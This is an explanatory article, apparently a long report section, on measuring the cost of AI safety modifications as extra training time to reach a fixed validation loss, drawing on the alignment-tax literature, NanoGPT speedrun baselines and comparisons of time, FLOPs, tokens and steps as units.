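# Measuring the Cost of a Safety Modification as Training Time to a Fixed Loss

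## What it means to price a safety modification in training time

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on a large body of text, adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside the network, to improve the predictions. Some researchers try to make models safer by redesigning part of the network so that people can more easily work out what it computes, for example by replacing the usual attention mechanism with a bilinear one. Others keep dangerous material out of the training text. Such changes can slow training. One way to price a change is to train the model with and without it until both versions predict unseen text equally well, then calculate the percentage of extra time or computation the changed version needed.

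### What goes into a training run

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The dataset in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) had 16.2 billion words and 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Its loss at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Loss is measured in nats, and lower is better. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, a model that spread its probability evenly would have a loss of about 10.8 nats. A loss of 3.0 nats means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 5%. Validation loss is the average loss over text that the developers held back from training, so a model cannot lower it by memorising.

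In each training step, the model processes a batch of tokens, and the training algorithm then updates the parameters once. Kaplan and colleagues mostly used batches of 524,288 tokens and ran 250,000 steps. Making the predictions takes about two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter per token, and working out the update takes about four more, so a model with N parameters that trains on D tokens uses roughly 6ND FLOPs. EleutherAI's *transformer math* sets this total equal to the hardware's speed, in operations per second, multiplied by the duration of the run. Practitioners often instead track throughput, the number of tokens that a run processes per second.

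SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, gives a sense of scale. It has 3.08 billion parameters and trained for 24 days in batches of 2.36 million tokens, with each graphics processor (GPU) handling 14,000 tokens a second, according to the configuration in timkellogg.me's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). The listed settings imply 384 GPUs, which together would have processed about 5.4 million tokens a second, or one training step every 0.44 seconds. Over the whole run, that comes to some 11 trillion tokens and, by the 6ND rule, about 2 × 10^23 FLOPs.

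Validation loss falls steeply at the start of training and then flattens. Kaplan and colleagues found that, after an initial transient, one formula fits this curve for models of all sizes. The formula is the sum of a term that depends only on model size and a term that shrinks as training continues. With large batches, the second term is about (2,100/S)^0.76 nats after S steps. That is 0.31 nats after 10,000 steps, 0.18 after 20,000 and 0.11 after 40,000, so each doubling of the run lowers the loss by less than the one before.

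### The alignment tax

The cost of a safety modification is a form of alignment tax, or safety tax, which the Alignment Forum's *Alignment Tax* defines as the extra cost of ensuring that an AI system is aligned, relative to building an unaligned alternative. The cost may be developer time, extra compute or lost performance. It can range from nothing, in which case nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to the loss of all the system's usefulness.

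Jan Leike, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of capability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, compute and payments to people who rate its answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the wall-clock time needed to sufficiently align a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text.

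Training to a fixed loss measures the performance tax on a single capability, the prediction of text, and expresses it as the extra training that would cancel it. If a developer does that training, its cost belongs to the compute part of the development tax. The measurement excludes the rest of the development tax, which can be large. Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3, the model it started from, with labellers and researchers included. The measurement also gives little information about time to deployment, which Leike counts from the end of pretraining. For GPT-3, the alignment work after that point took about nine months.

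Most studies of the alignment tax report it as a drop in test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, defines it as the pretrained model's score on a general evaluation suite minus the same model's score after safety training. Leike thought compute was a more natural unit. If an aligned model needs T% more compute to regain the performance it lost, he wrote, the tax is T%. He meant compute at the time of use. A model that must always produce two answers and keep the better one has a 100% tax. A training-time price applies the same idea to training, where the extra compute is needed once per model, however many people use the model.

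### Time to target, slowdown factor and price

The measurement needs two models, a baseline without the modification and a modified model with it, and a loss threshold, written L*, at which the clock stops. The time to target is the amount of a resource that a run has used when its validation loss first reaches L*. The resource can be minutes, FLOPs, tokens or steps. Dividing the modified model's time to target by the baseline's gives the slowdown factor:

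slowdown factor = (modified model's time to target) / (baseline's time to target)

price = (slowdown factor − 1) × 100%

Suppose the baseline reaches L* in 100 minutes and the modified model in 112. The slowdown factor is 1.12, so the price is 12%. If the modified model needed only 95 minutes, the price would be −5%.

People deciding whether to adopt a method can budget for the extra training time a modified model needs to reach the same loss as the baseline. On a run like SmolLM3's, 12% more training time would mean almost three more days on 384 GPUs. The difference in final loss after equal training budgets is harder to interpret. If the modified model ends 0.02 nats higher, it gives the right token about 2% less probability than the baseline does, in relative terms, and few people making the decision could tell from this whether the difference matters.

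The same gap in loss can also correspond to very different amounts of training. By the formula from Kaplan and colleagues, a model at step 10,000 needs about 930 more steps, or 9% more training, to lower its loss by another 0.02 nats. At step 40,000 it needs about 12,600 more, or 31%. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) converts losses into compute for this reason before comparing datasets and model sizes.

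An example from interpretability research shows how much a raw score can overstate a method's quality. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) built a tool that re-expresses the activity inside GPT-4 as a combination of a few features that people may be able to recognise. They replaced the original activity with this reconstruction and measured how much worse GPT-4's predictions became. On the usual scale, where zero is the performance with the activity removed altogether, the tool preserved 98.2% of the performance. But removing the activity does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well on that scale. GPT-4 with the reconstruction had the same loss as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

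### Fixed budget or fixed loss

An experimenter can compare training runs by the loss each reaches on a fixed budget or by the budget each needs to reach a fixed loss. Public contests use both methods. The NanoGPT Slowrun, from qlabs-eng, rewards the lowest validation loss within a set time, such as one hour on eight GPUs. The NanoGPT speedrun, the subject of *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, rewards the shortest time to a set loss.

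Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) argue in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* that the simplest way to settle which training run is faster is to choose a target error and time how long each run takes to first reach it. Researchers who propose a faster training method usually show two loss curves and point to the lower one, but real curves are noisy and often cross. Dahl and colleagues plot two runs of the same image classifier, which finished with validation errors of 24.0% and 24.4%. The curves crossed repeatedly, even when the plot showed only the best error each run had achieved so far, so which run was faster depended on when one declared training complete. Dahl and colleagues concede that any target is somewhat arbitrary, and conclude that researchers should agree on one before comparing methods.

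In a fixed-loss experiment, nobody knows beforehand how long the modified model will take to reach the threshold, or whether it will reach it at all. A fixed-budget experiment has a known length, and the experimenter can still derive a price from it using the baseline's loss curve. Roland and colleagues do this for a method that stores hazardous knowledge in removable modules. They record the baseline's validation loss about 100 times during training and fit a smooth curve. They then train the modified model for the full budget, take its final loss, and read off the curve the step at which the baseline had that loss. Dividing this step count by the baseline's total gives what they call the compute ratio. In a test on children's stories, the compute ratio on general material was 0.94, so the baseline would have reached the same loss in 94% of the steps. With the modified model's final loss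 as the threshold, the slowdown factor is 1/0.94, or about 1.06, and the price in steps is about 6%.

The accuracy of such a conversion depends on the loss curve used. *LeRoPE* (2026), which tests a new way of encoding word order, builds its curve from the final losses of baseline models of several sizes, trained with widely different amounts of compute. Because loss curves bend, a straight line between such distant points would overstate the new method's benefit, so the calculation uses the logarithm of compute to reduce the error.

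Readers also have to check which quantity a ratio puts in the numerator. The "compute multiplier" in *LeRoPE* is the compute the baseline would need to match the variant's loss, divided by the compute the variant used. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) defines its "relative compute slowdown" the same way, despite the name, and Roland and colleagues do the same with their compute ratio. All three are the inverse of the slowdown factor. A compute multiplier of 1.12 therefore corresponds to a slowdown factor of 0.89, which means the modified model needs about 11% less compute than the baseline to reach the same loss.

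### Why the price might decide adoption

People usually care about the price because developers will not use safety methods that cost too much. Leike argued that companies in a competitive market cannot afford a high price for safety unless everyone has to pay it, and that even 10% might be prohibitive, since customers can easily switch to another provider. His example was OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safeguards than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use, though he noted that the products also differed in other ways. His 10% concerned what customers pay or get for each use, whereas a training price of 10% is a one-off cost. It hurts most when a developer has no compute to spare and must release a weaker model.

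Researchers who work on such methods make similar forecasts about their own designs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models in which most connections are zero, which makes their workings far easier to trace. It calls these models "extremely inefficient to train and deploy" and says they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, which studies another interpretable design, reports that people always ask whether the design is any good, and says frontier developers probably wouldn't deploy it if it scaled 50% worse. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) counts difficulty of implementation as part of the tax, alongside lost capability, but training time does not measure that difficulty.

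Leike thought even a very high tax could be tolerable in one setting, the use of AI systems to do alignment research. If that research would cost 1% of a new model's budget before tax, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%. According to the Alignment Forum entry, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has pointed out two ways to deal with a tax, and a measured price is useful for both: developers can be willing to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it.

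### The argument that the tax can be negative

Some researchers reject the premise that making a system safer has to make it less capable. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that certain methods improve both safety and capability, so developers adopt them out of self-interest. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training steers the model towards the ones they prefer. RLHF made models less toxic, and every major developer adopted it because it also made them more useful. For example, Leike's essay reports that people preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. The case for a negative tax also rests on a 2022 paper from Anthropic, which found that alignment training improved large models but worsened the performance of models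 below about 10 billion parameters. If that pattern is general, a test on a small model can show a tax even when the same training would improve a large one.

Other results point the opposite way. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports Lin and colleagues' finding that RLHF weakened translation, reading comprehension and question answering. It also reports that Huang and colleagues trained a reasoning model on two safety datasets, and the one that made the model safer did more damage to its general abilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes from mixed findings that researchers should measure safety and usefulness together and not assume that improving safety must reduce usefulness. Nearly all the evidence on both sides consists of benchmark scores and human preferences. Validation loss on ordinary text would not show that an assistant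 had become more helpful, so the success of RLHF is weak evidence that a change to architecture or pretraining will reduce the training time needed to reach a fixed loss.

Readers of the essay on negative taxes also objected to its choice of baseline. One commenter argued that RLHF appears to have no tax only when compared with a model that had no such training. If the raters had rewarded helpfulness alone and ignored harm, the model would probably have been at least as capable, and the safety component would then show a small positive tax. Another commenter noted that money spent on the alignment method still carries a positive tax if the developer knows a cheaper way to gain the same capability. The same objection applies to training time. A modified model that trains 5% faster than an outdated baseline has a negative tax relative to that baseline, but a developer whose own recipe is already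 10% faster than the baseline would lose time by switching to it.

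## Choosing the test bed and the starting code

The extra training time that a safety modification requires depends on the baseline, so an experimenter first has to choose the starting code, text, target and hardware. Several public contests supply all four. Competitors train a model to a fixed target as fast as they can and publish their code. Each contest fixes some parts of the training run and lets competitors change others, so it suits a safety modification only if its rules allow changes to the part that the modification alters.

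### Older time-to-target benchmarks

DAWNBench, which Stanford researchers launched in 2017, measured how long competitors took to train a model to a set accuracy on a fixed dataset. Competitors chose the model, the training algorithm and the hardware, so any of these could explain a fast time. MLPerf Training, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has a closed division in which everyone trains the same model to the same quality, so it mainly compares chips and the software that drives them. Its open division allows other models. AlgoPerf, designed by Dahl and colleagues, fixes the model, the dataset and the hardware, and competitors change only the training algorithm.

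DAWNBench and MLPerf's open division would allow a redesigned attention mechanism, but competitors use their own machines, so comparing two entries does not isolate the effect of the design. AlgoPerf fixes the network. Measuring how much training time an interpretable architecture adds requires a test bed that fixes the hardware and the text but lets the network change.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

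The NanoGPT speedrun comes close to this. Competitors try to minimize the time it takes to train a language model on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs to a validation loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a public collection of web text. The rules are in the README of *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein, Rappazzo and colleagues, 2024), the KellerJordan/modded-nanogpt repository. The target comes from llm.c, Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model (124 million parameters). His code took 45 minutes to reach that loss on eight H100s.

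Competitors may not change the streams of training and validation tokens or use certain compiler settings, and they must show over repeated runs that the mean loss is at or below 3.28. Everything else is allowed, including changes to the architecture, batch size, sequence length and optimizer (the algorithm that computes each parameter update).

The README also defines the target mathematically, requiring the model to assign a probability of at least exp(−3.28 × 10,485,760) to the first 10,485,760 tokens of the validation text. This is equivalent to an average loss of at most 3.28 nats per token. The definition does not restrict how the model computes its probabilities, and competitors have used that freedom.

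The rule on data forbids even a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. In January 2025 a competitor, alexjc, reached the target in 2.77 minutes, when the record was 2.99, using a tokenizer with a vocabulary almost half the size that covered as much text per token. The smaller vocabulary saved parameters and computation at the network's input and output. Jordan and colleagues list the run as notable but outside the rules, because it changed the tokens. A safety method that removes dangerous documents from the training text would break the same rule.

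A second track has a target loss of 2.92, which Karpathy's 350-million-parameter baseline reached in 5.8 hours. The first record on this track, in January 2025, used a scaled-up version of the small model's code and took 29.3 minutes, about 12 times faster than the baseline. The small track had sped up about 15-fold by then, so most of the gain carried over to a model almost three times the size. By April 2025 the record on the second track was 24.5 minutes. An experimenter who has measured how much training time a modification adds on the small model can therefore repeat the test on the larger one in about half an hour per run, plus the time the modification adds.

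On a third track, the optimizer track, the score is the number of training steps needed to reach a target loss. The architecture and batch size are fixed, and competitors may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the initialisation and some hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate), according to Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). These rules exclude an interpretable architecture. A safety method that only alters how the parameters are updated could compete, but the step count would not reflect any extra time per step.

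The baseline on this track keeps changing. Prime Intellect, an AI company, let two AI coding agents work on the track for two weeks in spring 2026. In about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, they got down to 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, a later comparison of 18 models, lists a best agent run of 2,726 steps, and its percentages imply that the human record had meanwhile fallen to about 2,600. A safety-motivated optimizer that needed 2,990 steps would have matched the earlier human record but needed about 15% more steps than the later one.

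### Contests with fixed data or a downstream score

The NanoGPT Slowrun ranks entries by validation loss. It fixes the training data at 100 million tokens of FineWeb but restricts compute only loosely. Three tracks limit a run to 15 minutes, one hour or two hours on eight H100s, and a fourth has almost no limit. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) argues that speedruns filter out methods that learn more from the same text but take longer, such as very large models with heavy regularisation, which discourages memorising. The first baseline had 2.7 billion parameters and trained on the text several times over. Between February and late April 2026, competitors lowered the loss on the one-hour track from 3.402 to 3.195. On the unlimited track, they reached 3.001 with a group of models that trained for 68 hours on 32 GPUs. In March, Q Labs reported that a group of models with 18 billion parameters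 in total, trained on the 100 million tokens, matched a standard model trained on a billion tokens.

The Slowrun suits a modification that should help a model learn more from scarce text, but it is a poor place to measure how much training time a modification adds. It gives a loss at a fixed budget, which the experimenter would still have to convert into time. It also makes repeated passes over the same text, so a modification that makes memorising harder could look good here and have no advantage on fresh text.

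Karpathy's nanochat, a project for training small chat models, uses a test score as its target. The clock stops when a model beats the largest GPT-2's score of 0.256525 on CORE, which combines 22 evaluations such as multiple-choice science questions. OpenAI trained that GPT-2 in 2019 in 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPU chips, at a cost of about $43,000. In a January 2026 post that Willison (2026) quotes, Karpathy reported beating its score in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73. By 9 March the time was 1.80 hours, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*.

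Competitors on this leaderboard may change the training text, so it is well suited to testing data filtering. They must also show that a change works for models of other depths, which is useful for a safety method that people hope to use on larger models. But the choice of dataset alone can have a large effect on training time. When Karpathy switched from one public dataset to another, Nvidia's ClimbMix, the time fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02. An experimenter who compared a filtered version of one dataset with an unfiltered version of another could easily mistake such a difference for the effect of the filter.

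The test score is also noisy. Karpathy ran the ClimbMix version seven times with the same command and got scores from 0.251 to 0.268. Three were below the target. He recommends validation loss as a smoother measure for runs that share a dataset.

| Contest | Score | New architecture | Filtered training text | New optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun, small and medium tracks | Time to a fixed loss | Yes | No | Yes |
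| NanoGPT speedrun, optimizer track | Steps to a fixed loss | No | No | Yes |
| NanoGPT Slowrun | Loss after training on fixed text | Yes | No | Yes |
| nanochat | Time to a fixed test score | Yes, if it works at other depths | Yes | Yes, if it works at other depths |

These limits apply only to leaderboard entries. A researcher can take the speedrun's code, filter its training text, leave the validation text unchanged, and time training with and without the filter. The comparison is valid as long as everything else is the same for the two models.

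### The record from 45 minutes to 6.7 seconds

Anyone who uses the speedrun's code has to choose a version, because competitors have rewritten it almost a hundred times. The table lists some of these versions, taken from the *Modded-NanoGPT* README and the list of records in *N-gram hinted language modeling* (Brunborg, 2026).

| Date | Time | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 45 minutes | Karpathy's llm.c baseline |
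| 4 October 2024 | 24.9 minutes | Muon, a new optimizer |
| 14 October 2024 | 15.2 minutes | Several changes to the architecture and initialisation |
| 19 November 2024 | 5.03 minutes | Much longer sequences, with a faster attention program |
| 16 January 2025 | 2.99 minutes | Mixed long and short attention windows, among other changes |
| 24 October 2025 | 2.35 minutes | NorMuon, a variant of Muon |
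| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds | A learned correction to the output of attention |
| By October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | A large n-gram table, fewer layers, lower-precision arithmetic and a new optimizer |
| 28 October 2026 | 6.7 seconds | N-gram hints |

The early gains came largely from replacing an old recipe with better-known parts. Between January 2025 and the 39.9-second record, a typical record cut the time by only about 1%, often through faster GPU code or a better-tuned setting. As of October 2025, many of the latest improvements had not appeared outside the repository, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. A researcher who starts from a recent record will therefore be using some parts that no paper explains.

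Some records changed how the model is evaluated. In September 2025, competitors began letting the model look further back in the text during validation than during training. A 2026 record saved a quarter of a second by ruling out, during validation, next tokens that could not follow the text so far. Other records moved part of the prediction into tables. One cut the time from 104.9 to 99.3 seconds by adding a table of learned vectors indexed by pairs of adjacent tokens. The 39.9-second record used a table with 84.6 million rows for longer sequences.

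Herman Brunborg's 6.7-second run goes much further in this direction. The server's ordinary processors (CPUs) are mostly idle while the GPUs train the model, so Brunborg uses them to build a lookup table from 37 billion tokens of training text. The table records which tokens follow each n-gram, a sequence of n tokens. When the model has to predict a token, the program looks up the preceding tokens and gives the model the most common continuations as hints. Matches with long n-grams are rare but reliable, and the model learns during training how much weight to give the hints.

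The method works because language models learn little from text they have seen only a few times, and web text is full of quotations, facts and book excerpts that recur only occasionally. For example, Brunborg found passages from *Moby-Dick* and *The Merchant of Venice* in the validation text. Each passage occurs one to five times in the 37 billion tokens. A model without hints has a loss of 3.4–4.6 nats on these passages, so it typically gives the right token a probability of 1–3%. With hints, the loss is 0.03–0.19 nats, or a probability of 83–97%. However, most of the total gain comes from everyday phrases, such as birthday wishes and the wording of advertisements.

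Because the target is an average, a model can meet it despite high losses on some tokens if its losses on others are very low. If hints brought a tenth of the tokens down to 0.1 nats, the model could average 3.63 nats on the rest and still meet the 3.28 target. A network reaches 3.63 much sooner than 3.28.

Brunborg presents the run as a world record, and it cut the time by a larger percentage than all the records since January 2025 combined. It is up to the contest's maintainers to judge whether a table built from 37 billion tokens follows the rule on data. Someone measuring how a safety modification affects training time has reasons to avoid this code whatever the maintainers decide.

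### Why record code is a poor host for a safety modification

The clearest evidence comes from a course project in which three Yale students tried to beat the speedrun record, then 81.8 seconds. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a couple of dozen attempts, most of which made the run worse. When the students replaced the network's normalisation with a function called Dynamic Tanh, training broke down at every initial setting they tried. Replacing the activation function, the simple nonlinear operation inside each layer, made the run almost 10% slower, even after three rounds of work on the GPU code. Halving the width of one part of each layer saved about 13 seconds but left the loss 0.04 nats too high.

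The attempt that succeeded added something and replaced nothing. In a transformer, the attention mechanism lets each token gather information from earlier tokens and from itself. The network then adds the result to a running representation of the token, which already contains the token's own information. A method called Exclusive Self-Attention (XSA) removes the duplicate. If y is the output of attention and v̂ is the token's own contribution, called its value vector, scaled to length one, the students' version computes

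y ← y − tanh(α) · ⟨y, v̂⟩ · v̂

Here ⟨y, v̂⟩ measures how much of y points in the direction of v̂, and the model learns a separate number α for each attention head (one of several units that work in parallel in a layer). Every α starts at zero, so the network initially behaves exactly as it did before the change. An earlier version without α always subtracted the whole component and finished every run just above the target loss. With α, and with the correction applied in six layers, the model needed 30 fewer training steps than the previous 1,440. The change added 36 learned numbers to the model and brought the record to 81.2 seconds.

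The students' explanation is that a replacement has to beat a component that skilled people have tuned for months, whereas an addition only has to be better than nothing. This is a problem for interpretable architectures, many of which are replacements. If a researcher replaces the attention mechanism in the record code with a bilinear one, all the surrounding settings still suit the old mechanism. The slowdown factor then includes the loss of that tuning as well as any real disadvantage of the new design, so it will probably overstate the disadvantage. Retuning everything around the new design would fix this in principle, but experience from the optimizer track suggests that a thorough search can take a lot of computation.

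Record runs are also very short. The students tried several optimizers that keep slow-moving averages of past updates and concluded that these needed more than 1,500 steps to warm up, which is longer than the entire run. A safety method that takes effect gradually, for instance by removing connections a few at a time, could fail in a record run for the same reason but still work well in a normal training run.

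The students made sure that every new architecture produced exactly the same numbers as the old one before the first training step, usually by setting the new parameters to zero. This habit is worth copying on any code base. Several of their first drafts had bugs, and without this check it was hard to know whether an initial difference in loss was a real effect. A safety modification that adds a component can often pass the same test, though one that replaces attention usually cannot.

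The lookup table in the 6.7-second code is a further problem. It would give hints to both the baseline and the modified model, so a design that was slow to learn common phrases could appear to train almost as fast as the baseline, because the table would supply many of those phrases. The network would also stop training very early, when its progress may be a poor guide to how it would do later. A 5% increase in training time would be only a third of a second.

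### Older commits and cleaned-up baselines

One alternative is to start from an older commit, an earlier saved version of the code. An early version of *Modded-NanoGPT* trained a 124-million-parameter model for 5,100 steps and reached a loss of about 3.277 in under 20 minutes on eight H100s. A run of that length gives a modification more time to take effect, and the code has far fewer parts that depend on one another. Starting from old records also has a precedent in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce the speedrun's improvements. In each of its 19 tasks, the agent starts from the previous record's training script.

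Another advantage of the 18 October 2024 version is that it has been tried at a larger size. At 1.5 billion parameters, it matched the largest GPT-2 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline. Jordan and colleagues concede that some of the speedrun's techniques are unlikely to work at scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as logit softcapping, which limits how large the model's raw output scores can get.

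An old commit is an outdated baseline, however, and can make a modification seem to add less training time than it would to current code. The 45-minute version lacks improvements that competitors found within months, such as normalising the query and key vectors that attention compares. A safety modification that happened to include a similar normalisation might therefore seem to reduce training time.

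Srivastava (2025), in *modded-nanoGPT-remixed*, offers a compromise. He went through the speedrun's history, kept the parts that had become standard and built two baselines that reach the 3.28 target on eight H100s. The baseline with Adam, the usual optimizer, takes 10 minutes 15 seconds, and the one with Muon takes 6 minutes 7 seconds. Both are 12-layer transformers with ordinary dense attention, so each token can use all the earlier tokens in its document, up to a fixed length. He left out ingredients that were uncommon or whose effects were likely to vary between datasets, including sliding attention windows, the selective removal of layers and 8-bit arithmetic.

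The Adam baseline also shows that an old record can be misleading. The best time with Adam in the speedrun's own history was about 31 minutes, because competitors switched to Muon before most of the other improvements arrived. Srivastava cut that time by two-thirds by combining Adam with a modern architecture and better settings. A training run with a safety modification that took 20 minutes with Adam would have looked much faster than the old record, even though it took almost twice as long as a good baseline.

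For most architectural modifications, these two baselines are the best starting points. A researcher can replace the attention mechanism without adapting a dozen custom parts, and the runs are inexpensive. Q Labs puts the cost of 47 minutes on eight H100s at about $12, and at that rate a run with Adam costs less than $3. It makes sense to measure a modification's effect on training time with both baselines, because a new architecture may work better with one optimizer than with the other. The comparison should always be with the baseline that uses the same optimizer. The baselines also differ in other ways. The Adam version uses the same weights for the network's input and output tables, and the Muon version uses logit softcapping. Srivastava found these differences hard to remove with the compute he had.

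Neither baseline is the fastest available recipe. When he published them, the speedrun record was about three minutes, half the time of the Muon version. A modification might therefore seem to slow training only slightly because it has the same effect as one of the ingredients he left out. To check this, the researcher can add the omitted ingredients to both models one at a time and see whether the slowdown changes. If it grows sharply with, say, sliding attention windows, a developer who already uses them should expect the larger slowdown.

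## Choosing the unit: time, FLOPs, tokens or steps

Once the baseline code runs, the experimenter has to choose a unit for measuring how much training each model needs to reach the loss threshold, usually wall-clock time, FLOPs, tokens or steps. In the same two training runs, a safety modification can increase training by 53% in one unit and 2% in another, and both figures can be correct. The gap is informative because training time depends on how much text a model needs, how much arithmetic it does per token and how fast the hardware does that arithmetic, and the modification can change any of these.

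### What each unit counts and leaves out

| Unit | What it counts | What it leaves out | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | Minutes or hours on a particular machine | How much of the difference is due to the machine and the code | People who rent GPUs by the hour or have a deadline |
| FLOPs | Arithmetic operations | Memory traffic, communication between chips, idle time, number format | People who compare designs across machines or plan a larger run |
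| Tokens | Text processed in training | The cost of processing each token | People who are short of text |
| Steps | Parameter updates | Batch size and the cost of each step | People who compare optimizers at a fixed batch size, or who have GPUs to spare |

Training time reflects everything that slows a run, including factors unrelated to the modification. Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Efficiency Misnomer* that speed depends on the chip, the software framework and the programmer's skill. Speed can also vary between runs on the same machine, and Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023) mention hidden background processes and small differences in the chip's clock rate as causes in *No Train No Gain*.

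FLOPs avoid this problem, since an experimenter can calculate them from the network's dimensions. But a chip waiting for data performs no FLOPs and still costs money. *Estimating efficiency improvements in LLM pre-training* gives this as one of two reasons why FLOPs and hardware costs diverge. The other is that the same number of operations needs less hardware in 8-bit arithmetic than in 16-bit.

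A token count depends on which tokens are included, because some methods read text that they do not fully train on. Selective backprop, one of the methods that Kaddour and colleagues tested, computes the loss on a large batch of examples and then updates the model using mainly those with the highest loss. Counting only the examples used for updates would make the method look more data-efficient than it is. The lookup table in Brunborg's 6.7-second speedrun record is a more extreme case, because it draws on 37 billion tokens. That is about 550 times the 67 million that a network would process in 6.7 seconds at ten million tokens a second, about twice the speed of the speedrun code from late 2025. The count also depends on how repeated passes over the same text are treated. Every pass matters to a developer who is short of GPUs, while one who is short of text cares about the number of distinct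 tokens.

Steps are the easiest unit to distort. Dehghani and colleagues note that an optimizer can compute several updates ahead and count them all as one step. The speedrun's optimizer track limits the problem by fixing the batch size, so when Prime Intellect's agents cut the number of steps by 2%, they cut tokens by 2% as well. Unlike the other units, though, the number of steps sets the minimum length of a run for a developer with almost unlimited GPUs, because each update starts from the result of the one before and so updates can't run in parallel.

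### Evidence that the units disagree

Researchers often report one measure of cost and assume that the others would lead to similar conclusions. Dehghani and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing three language models on the same 64 TPU chips. The first was a standard transformer. The second, the Universal Transformer, reuses the same parameters at every layer, so it has few parameters but does as much arithmetic as a network with separate layers. The third, the Switch Transformer, contains many alternative blocks and sends each token through only one of them, so it has many parameters but does little arithmetic per parameter.

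The Universal Transformer performed well for its number of parameters and the Switch Transformer poorly, but the order reversed when they were compared by FLOPs or throughput. When Dehghani and colleagues enlarged an image model, the choice between adding layers and widening the existing ones also depended on which cost they considered. Their results are evidence against the common practice of matching parameter counts to make comparisons fair, because two models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in training cost.

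FLOPs and time can also diverge. In an unstructured sparse network, most of the individual connections are zero. Skipping them can reduce the theoretical FLOPs by orders of magnitude, but speed improves far less, because fetching numbers from memory limits current chips more than multiplying them does. The weight-sparse transformers that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues designed for interpretability are sparse in this way. If an experimenter left the zero connections out of the FLOP count, these models could appear to need little compute to train, even though their designers call them extremely inefficient. *The Framework Tax* (2023) reaches the same general conclusion from earlier research that FLOP and parameter counts often fail to predict real speed, partly because some operations are much easier to run in parallel than others.

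### Splitting training time into three factors

A simple identity connects time, FLOPs and tokens:

time = tokens × FLOPs per token ÷ achieved FLOP/s

The number of training tokens is the number of steps times the batch size in tokens. Multiplying it by the FLOPs per token gives the total FLOPs, and dividing that total by the FLOPs the hardware actually performs per second gives the training time.

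Applying the identity to both models and dividing one result by the other gives

slowdown factor = (T′ / T) × (F′ / F) × (R / R′)

where T is the number of tokens needed to reach the loss threshold, F is the FLOPs per token and R is the achieved FLOP/s. The primes mark the modified model. The ratio T′/T compares data efficiency, F′/F compares arithmetic per token, and R/R′ compares how well the two models use the hardware. Because the ratios multiply, a modification that is 10% worse on each has a price of 33%.

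Utilisation is the achieved FLOP/s as a share of the chip's peak. The speedrun's original baseline, Karpathy's llm.c code, trained a model with 124 million parameters on 10 billion tokens in 45 minutes, using eight H100s. By the 6ND rule, this took about 744 million FLOPs per token, or 7.4 × 10^18 in total, so the chips achieved about 2.8 × 10^15 FLOP/s. Their combined peak in ordinary 16-bit arithmetic is about 7.9 × 10^15 FLOP/s, so utilisation was about 35%. If both models run on the same chips in the same number format, the peak cancels out and R/R′ is the ratio of their utilisations.

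Throughput, the number of tokens processed per second, equals R/F. Training logs usually record tokens and time, which are enough to separate data efficiency from throughput. Separating throughput into R and F also requires an estimate of the FLOPs per token, and any error in that estimate produces a proportional error in utilisation. If the experimenter overlooks a fifth of the modified model's arithmetic, its utilisation will seem a fifth lower than it is.

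The same model can train at very different speeds. Schwartz's *Scaling GPT2* describes raising throughput for the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 from 650 tokens a second on a laptop to 3 million on eight H100s. Training on 10 billion tokens would take 178 days at the first speed and 56 minutes at the second. Both runs would need the same number of tokens and almost the same amount of arithmetic.

### The speedrun from 45 minutes to 140 seconds

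By late October 2025, the speedrun record was 2 minutes 20 seconds, and the model needed 0.73 billion tokens, according to *Modded-NanoGPT*. The baseline had needed 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens. The code had therefore become 19.3 times faster (2,700 seconds divided by 140). It used 13.7 times fewer tokens and processed 5.2 million tokens a second, compared with 3.7 million for the baseline, which is 1.41 times as many:

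19.3 = 13.7 × 1.41

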